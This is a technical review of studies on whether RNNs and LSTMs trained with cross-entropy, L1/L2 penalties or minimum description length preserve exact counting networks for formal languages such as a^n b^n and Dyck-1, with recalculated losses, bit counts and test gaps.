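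Every balanced step follows a closing bracket. Just before that bracket, the count was 1 and the same number of opening brackets had been read, so a small increase in a raises the counter by the same amount at both steps. The increase in loss at the balanced step cancels the decrease at the step before it. At all remaining steps a bracket is open, and increasing a only lowers the loss. With this output layer, the exact weights are therefore not a minimum for any set of Dyck-1 strings with at least one nested pair.

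Training can change the output layer, however. If the output is the sigmoid of k(h − ½), where h is the counter's value and k sets the steepness, then an exact counter with steps of 1 has a loss of at most ln(1 + e^(−k/2)) per step on this unit. This bound is 0.474 at k = 1 and 0.0067 at k = 10, and it goes to zero as k grows. The loss of the redundant output unit also goes to zero as its bias grows. Cross-entropy cannot be negative, so exact counters can get arbitrarily close to the lowest loss any network could have. The same holds for the squared error.

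Inexact counters can do this too, as long as they separate balanced from unbalanced steps on the training strings. Which of them does best at a large k depends on the gap between the counter's highest value on a balanced step and its lowest value on an unbalanced one. Keep b = −1 and write a = 1 + δ and U = 1 − ε, with both deviations small:

- After a single opening bracket, the counter is at 1 + δ.
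- After (()), it is at about 2δ − 4ε, or at 0 if that is negative.
- After five opening and four closing brackets, it is at about 1 + 5δ − 24ε.

The exact counter gives 1, 0 and 1, so its gap is 1. To match that gap, another counter needs δ ≥ 0, 4ε ≥ δ and 5δ ≥ 24ε, and only δ = ε = 0 satisfies all three. With a steep enough output layer, the exact network would therefore have the lowest loss on the same grid.

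The grid is therefore good evidence that the loss pulls a and U away from exact values while the output layer is shallow, as it is early in training, but it is weak evidence about where the loss is lowest when all the weights can vary. In this small network, that loss has no minimum at finite weights, and the exact counters lie along one of the directions in which it falls towards zero.

### Runs that start from the correct weights

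El-Naggar and colleagues also trained networks of this kind, starting some from random weights, some from the correct weights, and some from the correct weights with a trainable bias on the ReLU unit. They used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, for 30 passes through 10,000 strings, and kept the weights with the lowest validation loss. They report only the 119 of 190 runs that "converged", meaning that the loss fell substantially below its starting value. The table covers the runs on Dyck-1, where accuracy is the share of strings that a network gets right at every step.

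| Loss | Starting weights | Converged | Accuracy, up to 50 symbols | 52–100 symbols | 1,000 symbols | Mean first failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | random | 6 of 10 | 97.3% | 83.9% | 8.3% | 848 |
| Cross-entropy | correct | 10 of 10 | 100% | 95.5% | 2.9% | 844 |
| Cross-entropy | correct, trainable bias | 7 of 10 | 90.4% | 72.2% | 0% | 703 |
| Squared error | random | 12 of 35 | 90.5% | 62.4% | 0.4% | 846 |
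| Squared error | correct | 10 of 10 | 94.4% | 76.1% | 1.2% | 905 |
| Squared error | correct, trainable bias | 8 of 10 | 83.6% | 42.9% | 0% | 757 |

No run that started from the exact weights kept them. Without a trainable bias, starting from them made training more reliable and helped on strings of up to 100 symbols. On strings of 1,000 symbols, these networks failed at about the same point as networks started from random weights when trained with cross-entropy, and only somewhat later when trained with squared error. With a trainable bias, the networks that started from the correct weights did worse than the random starts at every length and failed earlier. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, three of the same researchers had already reported that single ReLU units learn steps of unequal size and that gradient descent has difficulty finding the right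 ones. In the 2023 runs from random weights with squared error, U clustered around 1, while the ratio a/b spread more widely, with a mean slightly above −1, so the typical counter goes up by a little less than it goes down. In the best of these runs, U tended to be slightly above 1, which partly makes up for the difference.

These runs look like the most direct test of whether training stays at an exact network, but the learning rate of 0.01 makes them hard to interpret. Adam's first step moves every weight with a non-zero gradient, however small, by about the learning rate. One step therefore takes U to about 0.99 or 1.01, which is 20 times as far from 1 as the edge of the grid. The strings of 1,000 symbols have an average count of 27, so U has to be within about 0.00002 of 1 to keep the accumulated error below half a bracket. Steps of 0.01 are 500 times that tolerance, so the optimizer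 would lose the exact weights even if they were a true minimum.

A run started from the correct weights counts as converged only if its loss falls well below that of the exact network. Making the output layer steeper is enough to lower the loss that far, so the drop does not show that the counter itself had to change.

Results differed somewhat on semi-Dyck-1, whose strings El-Naggar and colleagues made by turning each opening bracket of a Dyck-1 string into a closing one with probability 0.5. This raises the share of balanced steps from 5.5% to 65% and lowers the average count from 4.1 to 0.6. Training from random weights converged in only 5 of 25 runs with squared error and 1 of 16 with cross-entropy. The researchers were surprised that the networks that did converge mostly did better than those trained on the harder Dyck-1 strings, even when tested on Dyck-1. This may be because far fewer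 steps reward a counter that is too high. At least one network that started from the correct weights and trained with cross-entropy got all 100 Dyck-1 strings of 1,000 symbols right. But no trained network got more than seven of the ten Dyck-1 strings in a harder set, whose counts go up to a fixed value and back down again for 2,000 symbols.

### An LSTM built to count exactly

Lan and colleagues studied the same question for the LSTM in 2024. Nobody knows the necessary and sufficient conditions for an LSTM to count, so they could not characterise all exact networks as El-Naggar and colleagues had done. Instead, they built one exact network for a^n b^n, following the general recipe of Weiss and colleagues. It has three memory values, and its input at each step is a one-hot vector for the current symbol (start or end marker, a, or b).

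After every step, the memory should hold [1, 1, #a − #b], where #a and #b are the numbers of a's and b's read so far.

1. *The proposed change.* The first two memory values have a weight of 127 on the marker. The third has 127 on a and −127 on b. Since tanh(127) is 1 in computer arithmetic, the proposed change is [1, 1, 0] at the start marker, [0, 0, 1] at an a and [0, 0, −1] at a b.
2. *The input and forget gates.* Their biases are 127 and all their other weights are 0, so both gates are always fully open. The memory simply adds the proposed change at each step. The two 1s from the start marker stay where they are, and the third value counts.
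3. *The output gate.* Each of its three units has a weight of 254 on one symbol and a bias of −127. The unit's input is 127 if that symbol is present and −127 otherwise, so it opens for one symbol only. The rest of the network gets the first memory value after the start marker, the second after an a, and the third after a b, each passed through tanh.
4. *The output layer.* The three numbers that come out are all zero in only one situation, when the network has read a b and the counter is back at 0. The bias of the output layer holds the logarithms of the correct probabilities for that situation. Each column of weights holds the difference between the logarithms for one of the other three situations and the bias, divided by tanh(1) because a stored 1 comes out as 0.762.

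A softmax then turns the logarithms back into probabilities. Since the logarithm of 0 is undefined, Lan and colleagues add 1/16,383 to every probability before taking its logarithm. The probability of a b in the middle of the b's is therefore 0.99988 when one b is missing, and it rises to 0.999997 when many are missing, because tanh of the count is then closer to 1. The error does not grow with n, and the network is right on all strings from n = 1 to n = 1,500.

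The two stored 1s handle everything before the first b, and the counter handles the rest. The network has 108 weights and biases, more than 80 of which are 0 or nearly 0.

### The best of 3,360 trained networks

For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs of the same size with every combination of the following settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Training strings | 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 |
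| Random seed | five seeds |
| Penalty | none, or L1 or L2 with λ = 0.1, 0.5 or 1 |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | none, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Early stopping (ending training when the validation loss stops improving) | none, after 2 epochs, after 10 epochs |
| Initial weights | uniform, normal |

That makes 3,360 runs, of which 2,880 had a penalty. Each used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and lasted up to 20,000 epochs. The researchers chose the best network by validation loss. It came from a run with 1,000 strings (950 for training and 50 for validation), no penalty, no dropout and early stopping after two epochs.

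The longest training string had 21 a's, and this network is correct on every string up to n = 72. The validation strings ran from n = 22 to n = 71, so Lan and colleagues chose the network partly for its behaviour beyond the training lengths, although they weighted strings by probability, which gave the longest validation strings almost no influence. At n = 73 the network gives the end marker too much probability one step early and accepts a string with a missing b. One of its memory values acts as a counter, but it does not quite reach 73 and ends slightly below zero. The probabilities near the beginning of a string are also slightly off, which Lan and colleagues attribute to overfitting of the short strings.

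Its deterministic accuracy on strings up to n = 1,500 is 77.3%, compared with 99.87% for a network that always predicts another b. The lower accuracy is consistent with a counter that runs out well before the b's end.

The best network trained without early stopping or a penalty had a test accuracy of only 65.0%, but its cross-entropy on the training strings was 0.357 nats per step, against 0.358 for the exact network. Over the roughly 5,400 steps in 950 strings, the difference of 0.001 adds up to about 8 bits, though rounding could make it anything from almost nothing to twice that. Fitting ten parameters to chance patterns would save roughly as much. The unpenalized loss therefore ranks an inexact network first, by the small margin that the previous section predicts.

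### Slices of the loss surface

A network with 108 weights has a loss surface that nobody can plot, so Lan and colleagues looked at slices of it. They drew two random directions in the space of weights and rescaled each direction so that the part belonging to any one neuron was as large as that neuron's own weights. They then computed the loss at

θ + αu + βv,

where θ is the network's weights, u and v are the two directions, and α and β each take 51 values from −1 to 1. This gives 2,601 networks per slice. They marked the one with the lowest loss and measured its test accuracy. They did this around the exact network and around two trained ones, with these results (the loss first, then the test accuracy of the lowest point):

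| Objective | λ | Around the exact network | Around the best trained network | Around the best one without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.358 (100%) | 0.358 (77.3%) | 0.357 (65.0%) |
| With L1 | 0.1 | 250 (100%) | 16.7 (77.2%) | 18.5 (86.7%) |
| With L1 | 0.5 | 1,240 (96.2%) | 81.7 (77.2%) | 89.4 (96.2%) |
| With L1 | 1.0 | 2,480 (0%) | 163 (0.1%) | 178 (96.2%) |
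| With L2 | 0.1 | 37,200 (99.87%) | 42.3 (77.2%) | 58.0 (90.3%) |
| With L2 | 0.5 | 186,000 (99.87%) | 210 (70.4%) | 285 (91.8%) |
| With L2 | 1.0 | 372,000 (99.87%) | 420 (70.4%) | 569 (91.8%) |
| Description length (MDL) | none | 3,920 (100%) | 5,880 (78.0%) | 5,870 (69.7%) |

Lan and colleagues conclude that under L1 and L2, the slice around the exact network contains networks with lower loss and worse accuracy, and the trained networks also score better than the exact one. Under description length, the exact network is the lowest point of its slice and scores clearly better than the trained networks. They write that the lowest loss and perfect accuracy coincide only with this objective.

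The L1 and L2 results do establish that this particular hand-built network is not a minimum, because one neighbour with lower loss is enough to show that. But the lower-loss neighbours do not count worse as uniformly as the summary suggests. With L1 at λ = 0.1, the lowest point still scores 100% on strings up to n = 1,500. The L2 points score 99.87%, which is what a network scores if it makes one error in every string, as a counter that is off by one from the start would. This could easily happen in a slice, because moving away from the exact network also changes the weights that were 0, and one of those keeps the start marker from affecting the counter. If this is the explanation, these networks get no string entirely right.

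A slice is much weaker evidence that a point is a minimum. Two random directions cover almost none of a 108-dimensional space, and even the points nearest the exact network differ from it by 4% of the size of each neuron's weights, which is several units for a neuron with weights of 127. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their exploration cannot be exhaustive and that a perfect network might be an optimum of L1 or L2 somewhere else, though they consider this unlikely. Around the exact network, plain cross-entropy is also lowest at a network that scores 100%, so it does as well as description length on this test.

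### The penalties are far too large

The L1 and L2 rows have a more basic problem, because the penalties are far larger than the cross-entropy, which Lan and colleagues average over all time steps. The L2 losses in the table are in the ratio 1 : 5 : 10, the same as the values of λ. A cross-entropy of 0.358 is a thousandth of a percent of the smallest L2 loss around the exact network and less than 1% of the smallest around a trained one, so it has very little effect on which point is the lowest.

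A network with all its weights at 0 gives each of the three symbols a probability of one third, so its loss is ln 3, or 1.10 nats per step, with no penalty. This is lower than every entry in the L1 and L2 rows, including those for the trained networks. Under L1 with λ = 0.1, a network that predicts perfectly still has a higher total loss than the all-zero network if its absolute weights add up to more than 7.4. The absolute weights of the exact network add up to about 2,500. Its total loss is lower than the all-zero network's only if λ is below about 0.0003 for L1 or 0.000002 for L2, and Lan and colleagues tested nothing below 0.1.

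Some of this is due to the choice of 127. With the smallest inputs that saturate the gates and tanh units in 32-bit arithmetic, the absolute weights would add up to about 400, which would still give a loss of about 41 at λ = 0.1.

The comparison shows that an objective that penalizes every useful network also penalizes an exact one, which has little bearing on a well-chosen penalty. The 2,880 training runs with a penalty have the same weakness. They were hardly a fair test of L1 or L2, so it is not surprising that the best network came from a run without either. The case against smaller penalties rests on the argument that any penalty pulls a saturated gate open, not on these measurements.

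### How the description length adds up

Description length avoids this problem if its data term sums the loss over the whole training set, because the fit to 950 strings then contributes substantially to the total. The paper's set-up is ambiguous on this point. Lan and colleagues define cross-entropy as an average over time steps and write that it serves as |D:H|. The data term would then be less than 1, while the exact network takes thousands of bits to write down, so the empty network, at about 760 bits, would easily score better.

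The published scores do not fit that reading. Under the fraction code, the exact network takes about 1,350 bits:

- The 80 zeros in the recurrent part take 7 bits each, or 560 in all.
- The 13 weights of 127 or −127 take 19 bits each, and the three weights of 254 take 21, or 310 in all.
- The output layer has nine weights that are not round numbers, and it takes about 470 bits.

The hand-built network's reported score is 3,920, which leaves about 2,570 bits for the data. This is reasonably close to the total of 2,790 bits for 950 strings at 2.94 bits each. For the trained network, Lan and colleagues round each weight to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000. Such a fraction takes about 40 bits on average, or roughly 4,300 for all 108 weights, leaving about 1,500 of the reported 5,880 bits for the data. The two remainders should be almost equal, because the networks fit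 the data almost equally well, so some detail of the calculation must differ from the published description. But both remainders are in the thousands, which is only possible if the score uses a total over the training strings.

The objectives in the table are not comparable because some are totals and others are averages. With λ = 0.1 per step, the L1 penalty for a weight of 1 is about 780 bits over the training set, while the fraction code uses 7 bits for the same weight. λ would have to be about 0.0009 for the L1 penalty to equal 7 bits.

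### What the description-length result is worth

The exact network was almost certain to be at the bottom of its slice, because a step in any direction turns weights with short codes into arbitrary fractions that take more bits to encode. Ten such changes add more than 200 bits, while no predictor could save more than about 15 bits on these 950 strings, even by matching the frequency of every length. The inexact version of the hand-built LSTM with a forget-gate bias of 7 would also be at the bottom of its slice.

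The comparison between networks is more informative because the method does not guarantee its result. The exact network scores 1,960 bits better than the best trained one. Since the two cross-entropies are almost identical, Lan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to |H| and suggest that the trained network uses weights that contain more information than the task needs.

That may be true, but the difference, about 18 bits for each of the 108 weights, depends on the rounding. A maximum denominator of about 40 instead of 1,000 would shorten the code for each weight by about 18 bits and move the weight by less than a thousandth on average. If the trained network still predicted the training strings as well, which seems quite likely, the difference would be gone. Coarser rounding might even put the trained network ahead. The exact network's nine long output weights and its 127s could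 be shortened too. A fair comparison would shorten both networks as far as their fit to the data allows and then add up the bits.

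## Training that starts from an exact network

The ranking of two finished networks by description length depends on how coarsely their weights are rounded. Another way to test an objective is to start the search at the exact network and see where the search ends up. El-Naggar and colleagues did this with single counting units, but their optimizer's steps were too large to preserve exact weights. Abudy and colleagues ran the test on six languages, mostly with a search method that has no learning rate. Abudy's (2025) master's thesis, *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, reports the same experiments and adds the size of every penalty and a diagram of every exact network. Numbers not credited to either work are again new calculations from their tables and diagrams.

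### The languages and the starting networks

Four of the languages are a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2. The fifth consists of nested additions such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), in which each operand is a 1 with probability 0.67 and another bracketed sum otherwise. The sixth is a toy English with four vocabulary items: dogs, chase, sleep and think that. It allows relative clauses without "that", so "dogs dogs chase sleep" means that the dogs other dogs chase are asleep. These clauses can nest like brackets. For each language, the researchers drew 500 training strings from a probabilistic grammar.

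They used free-form recurrent networks, which are graphs of units with no fixed layers. Each unit has a bias and its own activation function, and a connection passes a value on either within the same step or to the next one. The exact network for a^n b^n has four working parts:

- A ReLU unit does the counting. It adds up its own previous value, 2 if the current symbol is an a, and a bias of −1. The count therefore rises by 1 on an a and falls by 1 on a b.
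- The output for b is 1 while the count is above zero and 0 otherwise.
- The output for a is 7/3, minus 3 if the current symbol is a b.
- The output for the end marker is always the sigmoid of −15, or about 0.0000003.

Setting negative outputs to zero and dividing the rest by their sum gives the probabilities. After an a, the outputs 7/3 and 1 become 0.7 and 0.3. After a b with some a's still unmatched, only the output for b isn't negligible. After the last b, the only positive output is the tiny one for the end marker, which becomes 1 when divided by itself. Of the network's 139 bits, its seven numbers take 65 in the fraction code, and its units, connections and activation functions take the other 74.

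For the three languages that need a stack, the exact networks also use multiplication units and step functions, and for Dyck-2 and nested addition they use rounding down (floor) and remainders. These let a network store a stack of brackets as one whole number in base 3. Opening a bracket multiplies the number by 3 and adds 1 or 2, depending on the bracket's type. Closing one divides the number by 3 and rounds down. The remainder after division by 3 gives the type of the last unclosed bracket. Abudy and colleagues let the search use whatever functions the exact network for that language uses. This is reasonable if the aim is to test the objective rather than the search, but it also makes the description of a stack much shorter than it would be with ReLU and tanh alone.

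At least three of the six starting networks came from a search that minimized description length, so it would have been surprising if a second such search had moved far from them. Abudy and colleagues took the networks for a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and Dyck-2 from the earlier evolutionary search of Lan and colleagues, and found the one for Dyck-1 in a search of the same kind. They built the other two, for nested addition and toy English, by hand. The thesis is inconsistent about whether the earlier search succeeded on Dyck-2.

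### How the genetic algorithm works

Description length has no useful slope, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks and repeatedly copies the better ones with random changes. It works as follows:

1. Create several hundred separate populations, called islands, of 500 networks each. In the first experiment, each island starts with one exact network and 499 random ones.
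2. Pick two networks at random from an island and score both on the objective.
3. Copy the better one and change the copy at random, for example by adding or removing a unit or connection, altering a weight or bias, or replacing an activation function.
4. Put the copy in the place of the worse network.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 500 copies, which completes one generation. Every 1,000 generations or every half hour, move 1% of the networks to another island.
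6. Stop after 25,000 generations or 48 hours and select the network with the best score.

The list of settings gives 500 islands, but the hardware description gives 250. Even with 250, a complete run tries about 3 billion networks.

The algorithm discards only the loser of each comparison, so it should drop the exact network only if another network scores at least as well. This makes the test easier to interpret than training with Adam from the correct weights. If the search does not find a better network, that is good evidence, though not proof, that random changes cannot easily reach one.

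The second experiment starts with a population of copies of the exact network, and the algorithm can change only their weights and biases. Abudy and colleagues added this experiment because L1 and L2 penalties are normally used on networks with a fixed architecture.

Both experiments compare four objectives: description length (MDL), cross-entropy with an L1 penalty, cross-entropy with an L2 penalty, and cross-entropy alone. With cross-entropy alone, nothing would stop the networks from growing, so the researchers limited |H| to three times that of the exact network. Most of the selected networks reached this limit, and several slightly exceeded it.

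### The a^n b^n case in bits

The first experiment, in which the architecture could change, gave these results for a^n b^n. The L1 and L2 penalties depend on the sums in the last two columns.

| Network | Network bits | Data bits | Total | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (starting point) | 139 | 1,531.77 | 1,670.8 | 7.00 | 15.00 |
| Selected under MDL | 139 | 1,529.39 | 1,668.4 | 7.00 | 15.00 |
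| Selected under L1 | 460 | 1,498.12 | 1,958.1 | 5.46 | 10.54 |
| Selected under L2 | 600 | 1,514.66 | 2,114.7 | 5.52 | 2.92 |
| Selected with no penalty, limited size | 430 | 1,488.17 | 1,918.2 | 33.95 | 110.80 |

The network selected under L1 encodes the data in about 34 fewer bits but takes 321 more bits to write down, so it is 287 bits worse in total. The savings come from chance features of the 500 strings. These strings contain 1,289 a's beyond the first in each, about two standard deviations above the average, so the frequency of another a is 0.7205 instead of 0.7. Matching that frequency saves 2.6 bits. The other 31 bits must come from more detailed chance features of the sample, such as which string lengths happened to be common.

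Minimizing description length also changed the exact network. Replacing the constant 7/3 in the output for a with 5/2 reproduces the published score of the selected network. The probability of another a rises from 0.7 to 0.714, which is closer to the sample's frequency. Both fractions take 13 bits, so the change shortens the encoding of the data by 2.4 bits without lengthening that of the network. No other fraction gives a lower total on these strings. The counter is unchanged, so this is the harmless kind of inexactness. The test gap is 0.1%, as expected from a probability of 0.714.

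The network selected under L1 scores better on the training objective than the exact starting network for any value of λ, because both its cross-entropy and its sum of absolute weights are lower. The same holds, with the relevant penalty, in 19 of the 24 evolutionary runs with L1 or L2. In the other five, all Dyck runs, the selected network has larger weights than the exact network but fits the data better.

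These comparisons rule out only one of the exact networks for each language. In the a^n b^n network, one can divide by eight both the counter's step and the weight from the counter to the output for b, and change the weight of −3 to −7/3. The new network gives the same probabilities on every string, but its absolute weights add up to only 3.7. The network selected under L1 would still beat it at λ = 1, but not at λ above about 19. A larger λ might well produce other rivals, which this experiment did not look for.

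The penalty also left out the biases. The exact network's L1 sum of 7 covers its four connection weights (2, 1, −3 and 1) but not its biases of −1, 7/3 and −15. A network could therefore store details of the sample in its biases without increasing the penalty. Including the biases would have raised the exact network's sum to 25.3, so it's unclear which network this would have favoured.

### Test gaps for all six languages

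The table gives the gap from the optimum on the test set, in percent. In each cell, the figure before the slash is from the experiment in which the architecture could change, and the figure after it is from the experiment in which only the weights and biases could change. A dagger means that the network gave zero probability to a correct symbol in the test set.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty, limited size |
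|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2† / 0.2 | 11.4† / 0.1 | 13.0† / 0.2 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2† / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5† / 1.1 | 10.7† / 1.2 | 15.1† / 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1† / 2.8† | 21.3† / 11.2† | 12.5† / 19.5† |
| Nested addition | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0† / 0.4† | 1.4† / 5.1† | 7.0† / 21.3† |
| Toy English | 2.0† / 0.8 | 12.6† / 12.7† | 21.0† / 39.3† | 39.4† / 38.4† |

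Description length gives the smallest gap in every row, apart from ties in the weights-only runs. The daggers are at least as informative as the gaps, because they mark networks that give a correct symbol zero probability and so exclude a string of the language. They appear in 25 of the 36 runs with the other objectives, but in only one of the 12 with description length.

The advantage of description length depends on how much freedom the search has. With a fixed architecture, the networks for a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n have so few weights that even cross-entropy alone does almost no damage, and L1 and L2 do about as well as description length. The L1 run on a^n b^n reduced the sum of the weights to 3.96 and ended with a gap of 0.2%, the gap an exact counter would have if it copied the sample's frequency of 0.7205. In these two languages, the standard penalties seem to have left the counting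 intact. The networks for Dyck-2, nested addition and toy English are several times larger, and the standard objectives produced errors in them even when the architecture was fixed.

Description length also fails to meet a strict version of the standard that Abudy and colleagues apply to its competitors. They argue against L1 and L2 partly because the test loss rose in every run that used them. Under description length, the test loss also rose for four of the six languages in the architecture search, by a negligible 0.1% for a^n b^n and Dyck-1 but by 2% for Dyck-2 and toy English.

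### Where description length replaced the exact network

The next table compares the description lengths (network bits plus data bits) of the exact networks and the networks that the architecture search selected under MDL.

| Language | Exact network | Selected network | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 139 + 1,531.77 | 139 + 1,529.39 | −2.4 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 241 + 1,483.91 | 241 + 1,483.91 | 0 |
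| Dyck-1 | 113 + 1,544.48 | 113 + 1,544.22 | −0.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 579 + 2,121.53 | 327 + 2,130.28 | −243 |
| Nested addition | 967 + 2,581.29 | 431 + 2,581.07 | −536 |
| Toy English | 870 + 2,232.74 | 414 + 2,231.96 | −457 |

For the last three languages, the search found much shorter networks. Abudy and colleagues point out that the hand-built networks were larger than necessary, and that MDL compressed them while keeping the data fit close to optimal. This seems right for nested addition. A network that follows the correct rule but nests with probability 0.316 instead of 0.33 would get both published scores, on the training and test strings. The gap is negative because the test set stops at 40 symbols and so leaves out the most deeply nested strings. A predictor that slightly underestimates nesting therefore does better on it than the true probabilities do.

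For Dyck-2, by contrast, the selected network takes 252 fewer bits to write down than the original but about 9 more to encode the data. Its test loss is 2% above the optimum. The original network was larger than necessary, but that does not fully explain the difference. The weights-only search found a 490-bit network that fits the training and test strings exactly as well as the original, and its total of 2,611.5 bits is still 154 more than the selected network's. On these 500 strings, description length therefore favours a network with the wrong probabilities over the shortest exact network that the experiments found.

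More data would probably reverse this ranking. The inexact network needs about 0.0175 more bits than the exact one per training string and 0.046 more per test string. At those rates, the exact network's better fit would offset its 163 extra bits after 3,500 to 9,300 strings. However, a longer search on the larger sample could find another inexact network that does better than either.

The tables do not show what the smaller Dyck-2 network does wrong. Changing only the probability of opening a new bracket does not reproduce both of its scores. The network could have a working stack and several slightly wrong probabilities, or a memory that fails on deep nesting.

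In toy English, the smaller network is wrong, because it gives zero probability to the next word of some grammatical sentence. If such failures cause the whole 2% gap and each adds 33 bits, they affect about one sentence in 370. None of the 500 training sentences can have caused such a failure, because it would have added at least 33 bits to the description of the training data, or made it infinite. At a rate of one in 370, a random sample of 500 sentences would contain at least one such sentence about three times in four. Abudy and colleagues used one random seed for the sample and one for the search, so they could not see how often the search selects a network like this. The weights-only search under MDL ended at a different network, with 552 bits, a gap of 0.8% and no such failures.

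### How little the test sets cover

For a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n, the test set contains every n from 1 up to 1,000 past the largest n in training, but strings are weighted by probability, so the long ones hardly count. The network selected under L1 for a^n b^n gives zero probability to a correct symbol, yet its gap is just 0.2%. A 33-bit error on every string from some length onward would produce a larger gap if that length were below about 25. So the network gets short strings nearly right and fails somewhere after that, but the failure barely affects its score. Without the dagger, it would look as good as the network selected under MDL.

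The Dyck test sets contain only strings of up to 10 symbols, although training strings could have up to 200. About 4.5% of the strings that the grammar generates are longer than 10 symbols, or about 22 of the 500 in a typical training sample. These longer strings account for 36% of the average loss in Dyck-1 and 38% in Dyck-2. The test is also easier than the training data in nesting depth, which matters most for a stack. No test string has more than five brackets open at once, so a network with room for only five could still have a gap of 0.0%.

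None of this makes the standard objectives look better, since their networks failed even these undemanding tests. But the small gaps under MDL are weaker evidence of exact generalization than the large gaps under L1 and L2 are of its absence. The case that MDL preserved exact counting depends on how little the selected networks changed. For a^n b^n, only one fraction seems to differ, and for Dyck-1, the sums of the weights are consistent with a single change from 3 to 2.

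### Gradient descent from exact weights

In their third experiment, Abudy and colleagues trained exact networks with Adam for 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, with λ = 1 for both penalties. Gradient descent cannot train a network through step functions or remainders, so they needed exact networks without them, which they had for only three of the languages. The Dyck-1 network is not quite exact by their own definition, since it starts with a gap of 0.8%.

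The table gives the test gap in percent and, in brackets, the change in the training loss in bits.

| Language | Gap at the start | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 0.1 | 0.2 (−2.9) | 0.5 (+11.7) | 0.3 (−0.6) |
| a^n b^n c^n | 0.0 | 0.1 (−1.2) | 0.9 (+7.0) | 2.1 (+3.7) |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8 | 1.0 (−0.3) | 5.0 (+17.0) | 4.4 (+18.7) |

The test loss rose in all nine runs, and Abudy and colleagues conclude that training drifts away from the exact solution under all three objectives. But the runs with a penalty drifted for different reasons than the runs without one.

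Without a penalty, the networks fitted the training strings slightly better than before. On a^n b^n, the final loss was within half a bit of the lowest possible with a constant probability of another a, and the test gap matches the one expected when that probability equals the sample's frequency of 0.7205. The network therefore seems to have adjusted one probability and kept its counter. The same harmless drift occurred under description length, but it is slightly larger here because gradient descent does not have to use a simple fraction.

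The training loss rose in five of six runs with a penalty, so those networks did not overfit. They gave up some fit to the data for smaller weights, as happens when a penalty is too strong. With L1 on a^n b^n, the cross-entropy over the whole training set rose by 11.7 bits, while the sum of absolute weights fell by only 0.69, from 56.86 to 56.17. If the objective had added the total cross-entropy to the penalty, training would have made it worse, so the cross-entropy must have been an average, as is usual in gradient training. Even averaged per string, the cross-entropy is only about 3 bits, against a penalty of 57. A network with all its weights at zero would therefore score far better than the exact one, as it would in the LSTM study of Lan and colleagues.

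The drifts in the table are small mainly because the runs were short. If an epoch was a single Adam step of about 0.0001 over all 500 strings, no weight could move by much more than 0.1 in 1,000 epochs. The sum of the weights changed little, which fits this, since some weights are as large as 15. At λ = 1, the minimum of the objective must be much further away, and the network would probably have become much worse with more training. The experiment shows that these exact networks are not local minima under a very strong penalty. A fair test of L1 and L2 would have needed several much smaller values of λ and runs long enough to converge.

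Abudy and colleagues could not run gradient descent on description length. They approximated |H| after training and found that it had risen from 274 bits to more than 5,500 for a^n b^n in every run, mostly because weights that had moved by tiny amounts needed long fractions to encode. They claim in their abstract that MDL favours perfect solutions "independently of the optimization algorithm", but every MDL run in the study used the genetic algorithm. Each evolutionary run could use 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while all the gradient runs together took less than an hour on a personal computer. They suggest a differentiable substitute for description length as one of two ways forward, and Shaw et al. (2026) have since constructed one for transformers in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*.

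## Searching from random networks with a description-length objective

Abudy and colleagues gave their search the exact network at the start. That network is normally unknown, so a useful objective must also lead a search to it from random networks. Lan, Geyer and colleagues had tried this several years earlier, with nearly the same genetic algorithm and |H| + |D:H| as the objective. As before, figures not credited to a study are new calculations from the published numbers.

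### Growing a network by small changes

The search covers free-form networks of any size. To measure |H|, Lan, Geyer and colleagues write each network as a string of bits. It starts with the number of units, then lists each unit's activation function, outgoing connections and bias. A connection consists of the number of its target unit, its weight in the fraction code, and one bit for whether the value arrives in the same step or the next. A connection to unit 6 with a weight of 1 takes 15 bits. The researchers set by hand how many bits each activation function takes.

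The algorithm starts with 125,000 random networks that connect inputs directly to outputs and have no hidden units. The researchers ran each task three times with different random seeds.

A counter needs a hidden unit, a connection from that unit to itself, an input to it and an output from it. Until all four are in place, the parts add bits to |H| without shortening the description of the data. A half-built counter survives only because the algorithm compares networks in random pairs, so it may not be paired with a better one for a while. But on 500 strings of a^n b^n, a complete counter shortens the description of the data by about 1,470 bits.

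### The comparison with ordinary training

For comparison, Lan, Geyer and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and Elman networks (simple recurrent networks with tanh units) by gradient descent on cross-entropy. They tried four sizes of each, with no penalty or with an L1 or L2 penalty at three values of λ, and ran each of the 84 settings with three seeds. The training sets had 100 or 500 strings. For most counting languages, the test strings covered the first 1,001 values of n beyond the training range. The researchers selected the best network of each kind by its test performance.

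The table gives the results for the larger training sets, with loss in bits per symbol. For Dyck-1, accuracy is the share of steps at which the network gives every impossible symbol a probability below 0.005. In binary addition, the network reads two numbers digit by digit and outputs the digits of their sum.

| Task | Hidden units (evolved / ordinary) | Accuracy, % (evolved / ordinary) | Loss (evolved / ordinary) | Lowest possible loss |
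|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 1 / 2 | 100 / 99.8 | 0.258 / 0.510 | 0.258 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 2 / 4 | 100 / 99.8 | 0.172 / 0.554 | 0.172 |
| a^n b^n c^n d^n | – / 4 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 0.135 / 0.636 | 0.129 |
| a^n b^2n | 1 / 4 | 100 / 99.9 | 0.172 / 0.347 | 0.172 |
| a^n b^m c^(n+m) | 1 / 128 | 100 / 98.9 | 0.268 / 0.451 | 0.269 |
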